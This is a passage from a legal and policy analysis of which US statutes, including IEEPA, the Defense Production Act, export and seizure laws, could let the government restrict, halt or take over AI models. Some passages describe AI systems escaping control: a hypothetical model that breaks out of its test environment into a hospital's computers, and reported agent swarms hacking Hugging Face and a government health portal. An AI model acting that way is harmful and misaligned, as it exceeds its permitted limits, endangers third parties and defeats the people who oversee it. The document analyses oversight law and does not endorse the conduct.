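Property can be blocked only if a foreign country or national has "any interest" in it. OFAC's rules count indirect interests and treat services and contracts as property. After September 11, Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity it suspected of supporting terrorism. The charity argued that it was an American corporation and owned its money outright. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the Seventh Circuit held that foreigners who stand to benefit from property can have an interest in it, even if someone else holds legal title.

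The U.S. Code also lists four things that a president may not regulate under IEEPA, even indirectly.

| Exemption | Main limit | Where it could matter for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal communications | Nothing of value may change hands | Messages between people on a foreign app |
| Donations to relieve suffering, such as food and medicine | The president can override it in some circumstances | Rarely |
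| Information and informational materials | Some exports already under control lose protection | Chatbot answers and published weights |
| Transactions ordinarily part of travel | Congress excluded IEEPA embargoes in force in 1994 | Researchers attending a conference abroad |

### Iran and Cuba

The government's best precedents concern Iran and Cuba. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, had studied sites for a nuclear plant on behalf of Iran's atomic energy agency and claimed that Iran owed it more than $3.4 million. After Carter froze Iranian property in November 1979, the company obtained court orders attaching some of it to secure the debt. In January 1981 Iran released the American hostages under an agreement that required the United States to cancel such attachments, return Iranian assets and send claims like the company's to an international tribunal.

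The Supreme Court upheld these steps in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). IEEPA's wording covered canceling the attachments and moving the assets, and the justices accepted that a president needs frozen property as a bargaining chip. The wording did not cover suspending the lawsuits, because a claim in an American court is not itself a dealing in Iranian property. The Court allowed the suspension anyway, partly because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle such claims with foreign governments. Government lawyers like this part of the ruling because it let a president go somewhat beyond the statute's text. But the Court called the decision "exceedingly narrow" in the 2026 tariff case, as the Congressional Research Service notes. No comparable history supports presidential control of AI.

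*Regan v. Wald* (1984) arose under the 1917 wartime trade law, which still governed the Cuban embargo. In 1982 Treasury stopped most Americans from paying for trips to Cuba, and some would-be travelers sued. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that Congress had preserved the president's power to tighten the embargo and that foreign policy justified the burden on travel. The case helps the government defend an order that pressures a foreign country by limiting what Americans do with their own money. Congress later added the travel exemption to IEEPA.

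### The TikTok and WeChat injunctions

In August 2020 Trump ordered bans on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. He cited IEEPA and an emergency he had declared in May 2019 over foreign threats to American communications technology. The Commerce Department then barred companies from offering the apps in app stores and from providing them with services such as hosting.

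A group of WeChat users won an injunction on September 19, the day before the ban was to start. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler found serious questions under the First Amendment because many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for the app. The government had strong general evidence of a danger from China, but little evidence that a complete ban would address it. Beeler suggested keeping WeChat off government devices as an alternative.

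TikTok won eight days later on the statute itself. The government argued that it was regulating commercial services, not the videos. Judge Carl Nichols answered that IEEPA forbids even indirect regulation of informational materials and personal communications, and that shutting down the service that carries them is indirect regulation. In October, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania agreed about informational materials in a suit by three TikTok creators. All of these rulings were preliminary, and Biden withdrew the bans in 2021 before an appeals court had decided whether IEEPA allowed them.

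Congress passed its own TikTok law in 2024, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) because of the risk that China could collect data on 170 million American users. The First Amendment is therefore a weaker defense for a foreign app than it seemed in 2020. But IEEPA's exemptions have not changed, and they still bind a president who relies on IEEPA.

### Software that nobody owns

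Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, which pools people's deposits so outsiders cannot tell whose money is whose. Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. Six users sued. Much of the system consisted of programs that ran automatically on a public blockchain, and its developers had permanently given up the ability to change or delete them.

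In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property. Property ordinarily means something a person can own, and an owner can keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone from using Tornado Cash, and the North Koreans could still use it despite the sanctions. OFAC's broad definitions did not change the result, because after *Loper Bright* the court interpreted the statute itself. Judge Don Willett acknowledged that the 1977 law fits modern software badly but left it to Congress to update. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

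### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 Trump declared an emergency over the International Criminal Court's efforts to investigate Americans and Israelis, and sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, which barred Americans from providing him with services. Two human rights advocates, Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, stopped giving Khan's office evidence and advice about crimes in Myanmar and Afghanistan, and then sued.

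In July 2025 Judge Nancy Torresen, in Maine, barred the government from punishing the two for that work. She found that the order restricted far more speech than its purpose required, because it applied even to cases with no connection to the United States or Israel. A New York judge had ruled similarly in January 2021 on sanctions from Trump's first term. Both injunctions protected the Americans who sued but left the sanctions on International Criminal Court officials in place.

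### Are weights and answers informational materials?

The exemption for informational materials is called the Berman Amendment, after Representative Howard Berman, who sponsored it in 1988. Treasury read it narrowly, and in 1994 Congress extended it to any information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include films, photographs and CD-ROMs. LawAI considers it unsettled whether the exemption covers sending a model's weights abroad.

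The government reads IEEPA's exemption for informational materials narrowly in two ways. First, OFAC excludes material that was not fully created at the time of the transaction. The Third Circuit accepted this reading in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), when it upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had marketed planning software to Iranian companies. But the court was deferring to OFAC under *Chevron*, which has since been overruled, so a developer could now ask for a fresh reading. Second, the Justice Department's 2025 rule against transferring Americans' bulk personal data to China and other countries, which also rests on IEEPA, exempts only "expressive" material, not technical or functional data.

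Each reading would let the government restrict only part of what an AI company offers. A file of published weights exists in full before anyone downloads it, so OFAC's test does not exclude it from the exemption, though the Justice Department's test probably does. A chatbot's answer is made of ordinary sentences but does not exist until the user asks, so the government would have to rely on OFAC's test to restrict it. Neither limit appears in the statute, and the words "any information" favor the company.

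The Berman Amendment's exception for controlled exports could help the government keep American model weights in the country. The exception refers to two sections of an export law that Congress repealed in 2018, so government lawyers would have to show that it now covers controls under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). It does not apply to imports, so it would not protect a ban on importing a Chinese model from a challenge under the Berman Amendment.

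### Banning a Chinese model

Washington had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models as of July 28, 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Officials were reportedly considering ways to discourage their use instead, such as procurement limits and security warnings (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). In October the Department of Homeland Security announced an order for civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and remove those they had. The department cited data protection and the risk of malware (Woollacott, *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

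That order is based on a 2018 procurement law and does not require an emergency. It also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). A lawyer fighting a nationwide ban could cite the order as the kind of narrower measure Judge Beeler suggested for WeChat.

A nationwide ban would probably go through Commerce's program for information and communications technology. The program relies on the same 2019 emergency as the TikTok order, and Trump has extended that emergency to May 2027 (PolicyRisk, *National Emergency on Shady Tech Supply Chains Extended One Year*, 2026). In 2024 Commerce used the program to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States, and Kaspersky left the market without a court ruling on the ban. In August 2026 Trump took the same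 approach to foreign power equipment, and the Energy Department must issue rules by December 24 (White & Case, *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment*, 2026).

If DeepSeek runs a chatbot on its own servers in China, it clearly has an interest in the service. The government could also cite evidence of danger, such as a test described by TechRepublic in which a DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The TikTok rulings would be the main obstacle, because a ban would cut off a service that delivers information. But the government has better replies than it had in 2020. People who talk to a chatbot are not exchanging personal messages with each other, OFAC's test might exclude its answers, and users can easily switch to another chatbot, which many WeChat users could not do.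 *TikTok v. Garland* supports the concern about data, but Congress's 2024 law would probably not cover an ordinary chatbot, because it applies to apps on which users see what other users post.

### Sanctions on a foreign lab

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese AI developers (SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). House Republicans had already drafted a bill aimed at distillation. The bill would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models through improper queries, and consider them for the Commerce Department's blacklist and IEEPA sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Huizenga, offered a version in June as an *Amendment to Rules Committee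 Print 119–33* (2026).

Another section of IEEPA already lets a president block the property of foreigners who commit economic espionage through computer networks. A lab accused of distillation would argue that it opened accounts, asked a model questions and kept the answers, and that this may have broken a contract but did not steal a secret.

Commerce's blacklist, the Entity List, does less than IEEPA sanctions. It limits only what people may send to a listed company, so an American could still use that company's model. IEEPA sanctions would freeze a lab's American assets and forbid Americans to pay it or work for it. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

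*Dames & Moore* helps the government here, since IEEPA was written to reach foreign companies' property. A court could still block a designation that rests on thin evidence. In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021), a federal judge blocked an IEEPA-based ban on investing in the phone maker Xiaomi after the Pentagon labeled it a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had cited little more than Xiaomi's spending on 5G and AI and an award its founder received from the Chinese government.

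The rulings on the International Criminal Court would help Americans who work with a sanctioned lab. An academic who advises the lab's researchers on safety testing, or writes a paper with them, could argue that the ban on services punishes speech. Winning that argument would protect the academic, but the lab's assets would stay frozen.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

IEEPA is better suited to rules on foreign cloud customers than to a ban on a model. In January 2024 Commerce proposed the reporting rule for cloud companies that Biden had ordered. The rule would also require the companies to verify who their foreign customers are and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The customers satisfy IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest, and section 1702 expressly lets a president demand records and reports. LawAI notes that this use of IEEPA was much less controversial than the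 DPA reporting rule.

*Regan v. Wald* supports burdening Americans in order to control dealings with foreigners, which matters here because a company has to check every customer to learn which ones are foreign. The TikTok rulings would give a challenger little help, since the rule would govern who rents machines and what they train, without cutting off anyone's access to information. *Van Loon* would not help either, because a cloud company owns its machines and can shut a customer out. A company would have a better claim if officials could inspect customer records on demand, because in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made hotels hand over guest registers without a chance to object first.

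The proposal relies on a national emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, so companies would report only deals that could train a model usable for such attacks. A rule meant to slow China's progress in AI generally would need a different emergency. By January 2026, Commerce was pursuing similar checks under export law. According to Mayer Brown (2026), applicants for certain chip licenses had to submit their customers' identity-checking procedures and confirm that no prohibited party would get remote access.

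### Limits on investment abroad

Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology took effect in January 2025 under the emergency Biden had declared in 2023. It bars Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. It also requires them to notify Treasury of many investments in companies whose systems exceed 10^23. A system trained with 5 × 10^24 operations therefore falls under the notification requirement, unless its training data are mainly biological sequences, in which case the ban applies.

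Buying part of a Chinese company clearly involves a foreign interest, and *Regan v. Wald* again supports the government. *Xiaomi* would weaken the government's case only if officials singled out a company on weak evidence. In December 2025 Congress included outbound investment controls in the annual defense law, so a president no longer has to rely on IEEPA alone.

### Published weights

Suppose a company in Ohio downloads a Chinese lab's published weights and runs them on its own servers, sending the lab no money or data. *Van Loon* would help the company, but the cases differ because nobody could own or change the Tornado Cash programs, whereas the company can delete or retrain its copy of the weights. The copy is probably property, but the government would have difficulty showing that a foreign party has an interest in it.

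Government lawyers would point to the lab's license terms and any copyright it holds, and would stress the statute's phrase "any interest". This argument might succeed if the license requires payments or lets the lab withdraw permission, but it is weak if the license lets everyone use, change and sell the model. The download itself looks more like an import, but if the government treats it as one, the company can invoke the Berman Amendment.

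A president could instead order American websites not to host the files, as Commerce did with app stores in 2020. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A hosting ban under IEEPA would face Judge Nichols's objection to indirect regulation, and it would not remove copies already on American computers.

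An American developer that wants to publish weights has additional defenses. The government would have difficulty identifying a foreigner with an interest in the files before anyone abroad downloads them, and the developer could raise the free speech arguments from the encryption cases.

### An American model for American users

IEEPA is hardest to apply to an order about an American company that trains a model in Texas for American customers. The government has to show a threat from abroad and, separately, a foreign interest in the property it wants to control. It might persuade a court that the threat exists by arguing that foreign spies will steal the weights or that hostile governments will misuse the model, but the risk of theft does not give the spies a property interest in the weights.

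The government would look for other foreign links:

| Link | Does it give a foreigner an interest in the chips or weights? |
|---|---|
| An Abu Dhabi fund owns 6 percent of the developer and a Japanese company owns 11 percent | Probably not, because shareholders own shares and the company owns its assets |
| A Taiwanese company made the chips, and the developer has paid for them | No |
| A foreign lender holds the chips as security for a loan | Yes, in those chips |
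| A Canadian engineer on the project holds stock options | Probably not, for the same reason as the shareholders |
| A customer in Paris has paid for access to the finished model | Perhaps in the contract, but not in the weights |

Treasury's practice undercuts the argument about shareholders. It treats a company as blocked when people under sanctions own at least half of it, but the foreign shareholders here own 17 percent and are not under sanctions. The government would reply that "any interest" has no minimum and that the court in *Global Relief* looked past legal title. But Treasury suspected the charity in that case of raising money for people abroad, while the developer is training a model to sell to Americans. An American company also has stronger constitutional protection than a foreign lab. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the government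 generally needed a warrant to freeze the assets of an Oregon charity.

Even a genuine foreign interest may justify only a narrow order. If a lender in Tokyo has a claim on 5,000 of the developer's 50,000 chips, the government could try to restrict those 5,000, but the loan gives it no obvious basis for restricting the other 45,000 or the weights.

The president would have a stronger case for setting conditions on the developer's foreign business. LawAI suggests that the government could require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The customers would supply the foreign interest that IEEPA requires, but the developer would still raise the Berman Amendment, and it could avoid the evaluations by selling only at home. A president could also ban imports of the chips the developer needs, since even the majority in the tariff case accepted that IEEPA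 allows import bans. An import ban would still have to address a foreign threat, and the developer could keep training on chips it already owned.

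## Stopping a training run or taking over a model

A president who wanted to stop a training run in Texas would get little help from IEEPA or export control law, since the run may involve no foreigner and send nothing abroad. Those laws would also give little support to an order forbidding a developer to release a model to Americans. Lutnick's June letter did cut off American users, but only because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign. A developer that checks nationality could obey a similar letter and keep serving Americans.

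A developer could fairly easily obey an order to halt a training run, because training software saves copies of the weights along the way and the run can later resume from the last copy. It is harder to find a statute that lets the government give such an order. The best candidate is the DPA's allocation power, because officials once relied on almost the same statutory wording to close mines.

### Orders that stopped production

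During the Second World War, the War Production Board issued hundreds of limitation orders, which capped or banned the production of civilian goods to save metal, machines and workers for the military. The board ended civilian car production in February 1942. That October it ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their miners and equipment could go to copper mines and other war work.

The wartime statute let the president allocate materials and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary. Congress reused those words in the DPA in 1950 but dropped the requirement that defense needs be causing a shortage.

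The Supreme Court read the wartime language broadly in *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944). A fuel dealer in Washington had delivered oil without collecting ration coupons, and officials barred it from dealing in fuel oil for a year. The Court held that the power to allocate a scarce product includes the power to cut off a dealer who diverts it. It added that officials could not use such an order solely to punish.

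The Truman administration issued similar orders under the DPA itself. In October 1950 it banned the construction of new places of amusement. In November 1951 it banned the manufacture of color television sets, which had just reached the market, to save materials and electronics engineers for defense work. That ban lasted until March 1953. CBS, which had the only government-approved color system, had already agreed to stop production. The ban led to no court ruling on the Act.

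The television order is the closest precedent for stopping a frontier model, because it kept a new technology off the market nationwide. Commerce's current rules also help the government, because they let an allocation directive require a company to "stop or reduce production of an item" or forbid it to use selected facilities.

But each of these orders moved something scarce from one use to another. The miners could go to copper mines and the engineers to radar work. An order that stops a training run because the model might be dangerous doesn't redirect the chips, and the developer could use them the next day to train a different model. Commerce's rules reflect the older purpose of redirecting scarce resources. They allow allocation only when the priorities power cannot meet defense needs, or when using it would severely disrupt the civilian economy for a long time. They also forbid the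 department to make one company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

A ban on releasing a finished model domestically is even harder to describe as allocation. The government might limit how many chips a developer devotes to selling remote access, since that takes many, but publishing the weights takes almost none.

### Taking over a plant or a network

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act gives the president the clearest surviving power to seize a factory in peacetime. The president first places an order for "articles or materials" whose purchase Congress has authorized "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" or the atomic energy program. If the company refuses the order or fails to fill it, the president may take "immediate possession" of its plant and operate it to make the goods. Willful refusal can also bring up to three years in prison.

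This seizure provision probably would not cover a developer's general-purpose model, because Congress has not bought it exclusively for the military. A version built only for weapons or intelligence work might qualify, if a judge accepted that software counts as an "article". Even then, the provision would let the government run a data center but not shut one down for safety. Officials would also need engineers willing to work for them, and many developers rent their machines from cloud companies that have not refused the government anything. Another law allows similar seizures when the country is at war or war is imminent, but it is also meant for obtaining supplies.

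The DPA's expired requisition power came closer to letting a president take a copy of a model's weights. It covered equipment, supplies, materials and facilities, and required three findings: that the property was needed for national defense, that the need was too urgent to wait or to look for another source, and that the government had exhausted other ways to get it on fair terms. The Pentagon would have struggled to make the second finding about Claude in February 2026, because other leading developers had reportedly accepted its terms. Congress would have to revive the power before a president could use it.

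Section 706 of the Communications Act is broader in one respect, since it lets the president close a facility as well as use it. Congress extended it to wire communications in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor. Once the president proclaims "a state or threat of war involving the United States", he may close "any facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment or let a government department control it. These powers last until six months after the threat ends.

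The Act's definition of wire communication includes the equipment and services "incidental to such transmission". The section most plausibly covers the fiber lines and network equipment that connect a data center to the outside world. Government lawyers could argue that the data center itself is also covered, because customers' questions and the model's answers travel by cable, but the same argument would cover a bank's computers. Closing the outside connections could help contain a model that was attacking other systems, but training could continue because the traffic between chips stays inside the building. An accident at an American company would also not be a threat of war, although a foreign government's theft or misuse of the model might be part of one.

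Cutting the electricity would get around the wording of section 706, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. Backup generators are one obstacle, since data centers in two recent incidents kept running on their own power after losing grid power. If the company does not act voluntarily, the researchers think a court order is the realistic route.

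### Secrecy orders and nuclear data

Two secrecy laws let the government restrict technical information inside the country without showing that anyone has exported it, but both are far too narrow to cover a whole frontier model.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications. If a defense agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order that it "be kept secret" and withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. About 6,000 orders are in force. In 1978 the office imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. It lifted the order within months, after public protest.

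Such an order could stop a developer from publishing a training method described in an application, but not from training a model. A developer that keeps its methods as trade secrets never files an application, so the law would not apply to it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies whether or not anyone has filed an application. It defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, or concerning certain nuclear materials, unless the government has declassified it. Officials read this to cover information that private people work out for themselves. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had relied on public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar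 information, so no appeals court ruled.

If a model could produce a workable bomb design, the government could ask a court to stop the developer from releasing it with that ability. This is probably the strongest existing legal basis for blocking domestic publication of model weights. A judge might ask whether a file of numbers is "data concerning" weapons or only a tool that can produce such data. The developer could also remove the ability and release the rest of the model. The law does not cover models that are dangerous because of their biology or hacking abilities.

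### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, even in an emergency. Courts distinguish sharply between occupying property and restricting its use.

In 1943 President Roosevelt seized coal mines to prevent a strike. One company's owners kept running their mine under government control, but the Supreme Court still held in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) that this was a taking, and the government had to pay about $2,241 for losses caused by a wage order. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over an Omaha laundry for more than three years, and the Court held that the government owed compensation for lost customers as well as rent. If the government took over a developer's data center, the developer could likewise seek compensation for customers who moved to a rival.

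The owners of the gold mines also asked for compensation, but the Supreme Court refused in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). The government had not occupied the mines or wanted the gold, and the Court was reluctant to make the government pay for temporary wartime restrictions. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because he thought a forced closure to free up workers amounted to a temporary taking.

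Courts would examine a peacetime halt more closely. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), they usually weigh the economic loss, how far the order upsets the owner's reasonable expectations, and the kind of government action involved. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), however, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building houses was not automatically a taking, so an AI developer forced to wait 90 days would have a weak claim.

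Seizing a copy of the weights falls between these cases. The developer would still have its own copy and could keep selling access, but it would lose the power to exclude others, which is most of what makes secret weights valuable. The *Monsanto* ruling on pesticide data supports a claim for that loss. The loss would be much smaller if officials guarded the copy and used it for testing than if they gave it to competitors.

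The government cannot make an unauthorized seizure lawful by paying compensation. A company can ordinarily claim compensation only for an act that Congress authorized. If no statute supports the seizure, the company's remedy is to have a court set the order aside.

### A 90-day halt

Suppose Congress renews the DPA without changing Title I. A developer is training a model on 40,000 chips in its own Texas data center. The partly trained model breaks out of its test environment and gets into a hospital's computers before staff stop it. On January 11, 2027, the commerce secretary orders the developer not to continue that run at any facility through April 10, while officials study the incident. The order cites section 101 and lets the developer use its chips for anything else.

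The government should win on the trigger, because a break-in at a hospital threatens critical infrastructure, which the Act counts as part of national defense. Real incidents would support the finding. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company, and other OpenAI agents that broke into a nonpublic Australian government health portal. The developer's best reply is that Commerce's own rules require a supply problem and the order identifies none. An agency has to follow its rules until it changes them (*Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, 1954), but the president could avoid this problem by signing the order personally or having Commerce amend the rules.

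The government's brief would start from the breadth of the allocation clause, arguing that a data center is a facility and that a ban on using it for one run is a condition on its use. It would then point out that in 1950 Congress chose words under which officials had closed an industry, and that the Senate report on the bill mentioned stopping production of an item. Fourteen months after the Act passed, the administration that had asked for it was using it to ban color televisions. The government would argue that a 90-day pause for a single run is modest by comparison.

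The developer would answer that nobody receives anything under this order. The company keeps all 40,000 chips and may use them for anything except making the product officials fear. That is safety regulation, which Congress normally authorizes through laws with standards and procedures, as it has for drugs and aircraft. Dropping the wartime shortage requirement made the power easier to use, but the law still governs supplies rather than product safety.

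The developer has the better argument here, even without the major questions doctrine. The government could strengthen its case by rewriting the order. If agencies urgently needed 40,000 chips to find flaws in the software that runs the power grid, Commerce could assign the chips to that work for 90 days, which would stop the training run. That order would be much like the one that closed the gold mines. A judge might ask whether the agencies really needed those chips or were using the grid as a pretext, especially if other companies had idle machines.

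Under the major questions doctrine, the cost of the halt would not help the developer much. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, 40,000 chips for 90 days cost $172.8 million, about a third of one percent of Ward's $50 billion. The developer would instead stress the size of the power, since a government that can stop one run by calling it allocation can stop all of them, or require permission before any begins. The administration's own June order on testing gave it no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Members of Congress have proposed bills to create such a power. The government would reply that the halt concerns security, where the doctrine may carry less weight.

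If the developer lost on the statute, a constitutional challenge would probably fail too, because the order responds to a break-in and does not depend on anything the model might say. Halting training does have some effect on speech, and courts protect some steps that come before publication. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. An order against publishing the finished weights would face the stronger objections raised in the encryption cases.

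The developer's more practical complaint is due process, because the secretary acted without a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop a strip mine at once when it put the public in imminent danger. Operators could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. An order that froze a training run for 90 days without giving the developer a chance to respond would be much easier to attack than one that offered a prompt hearing.

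The developer might care more about the delay than the rent. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a field where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A 90-day order would last about twice as long and apply to only one competitor.

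### Laws written to stop a model

After the June order against Anthropic, Rozenshtein argued that Congress must set standards and a defined process if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government stop or discourage the release of any model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe, with limits to keep that power from becoming too broad.

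In October, Politico published a draft bill based on those ideas. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describe its terms. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a considerably stronger proposal, which the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI*.

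| | October draft bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One federal court in Washington, on a petition from Commerce | A qualified agency, through a defined administrative process |
| What would justify a block | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | A model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security |
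| What the government could stop | A model's release or use | A release or an internal training run |
| How long a block would last | 45 days at first | The summary gives no fixed term |

The October draft would make the hypothetical halt very hard to get. Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the next escape was imminent and likely to cause harm on that scale, and a break-in at one hospital might not be enough. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Hashim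 concludes that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

That conclusion depends on how much today's law allows. Export controls worked quickly in June, but nobody tested them in court, and the other statutes give the government little to use against a model at home. The draft would at least give the government a power to block domestic use that a judge could not dismiss as a misreading of a law about supplies. In exchange, the government would give up fast, uncertain powers for a slower one with a high threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas on slowing AI were too new to have become legislative text.

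The November outline would make the halt much easier to defend. The agency would have to show that the developer's safeguards had not kept up with the model, and an escape during training is direct evidence that they had not. Parekh calls the result close to a license to train, because the government could act even without an imminent risk. Amodei also wants a legal waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. Parekh puts the wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

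A statute like this would largely end the dispute over whether the government has the power to act, and lawsuits would instead be about whether an agency had measured a model's abilities properly and treated companies alike. Developers could still bring constitutional claims. The Cato Institute worries that disclosure duties, nominally voluntary standards and aggressive auditors could together push companies to narrow the lawful speech their models produce. Complying with the statute would not protect a developer from lawsuits over harm. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), writes that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that states should remain free to go further in most areas.

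Congress has not decided who should have the power to stop a model. Law360 reports that the kill-switch bill would give it to Homeland Security, and that its sponsors cited the Hugging Face hack. A separate Senate proposal from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar stalled over disagreements with Anthropic, which objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*.

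## Pressure through contracts and voluntary agreements

The executive branch can influence AI developers without an emergency statute. It can refuse to buy from them, or it can ask them to cooperate. If a developer agrees to a request, there is no order for a judge to review.

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government may choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys, much as a private business may. But a private business can't declare a supplier a danger to the country and order others not to do business with it, as the Pentagon tried to do to Anthropic in 2026.

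### The orders against Anthropic

Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance existed only in its contract terms, because the company could not see how the military used Claude or block a particular use. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

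Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 contained a second threat besides the Defense Production Act (DPA). He could instead designate the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from contracts on security grounds. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, the administration announced three measures on social media:

- Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months to phase it out at agencies such as the Pentagon.
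- Hegseth told the Pentagon to make the designation.
- Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The following week the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, formally designated the company under two statutes (Mayer Brown, 2026).

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defense law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
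| Whose interference counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| What the agency can protect | National security systems | Most information technology it buys |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25 |

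Anthropic sued in federal court in San Francisco and in the D.C. Circuit on March 9, because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 Act to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

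The D.C. Circuit, however, declined on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The August judgment

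Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The government's weakest measure was its ban on contractors doing any business with the company. Its lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the ban and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant it literally. She refused, because he had ordered companies to comply "effective immediately" and had never withdrawn the order.

The designation itself failed on the wording of section 3252. The statute covers adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as describing covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The Pentagon argued that a company so hostile might secretly tamper with its next model, but Lin found no evidence that it would. She added that any software supplier could tamper with an update, so if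 distrust were enough, a secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found difficult.

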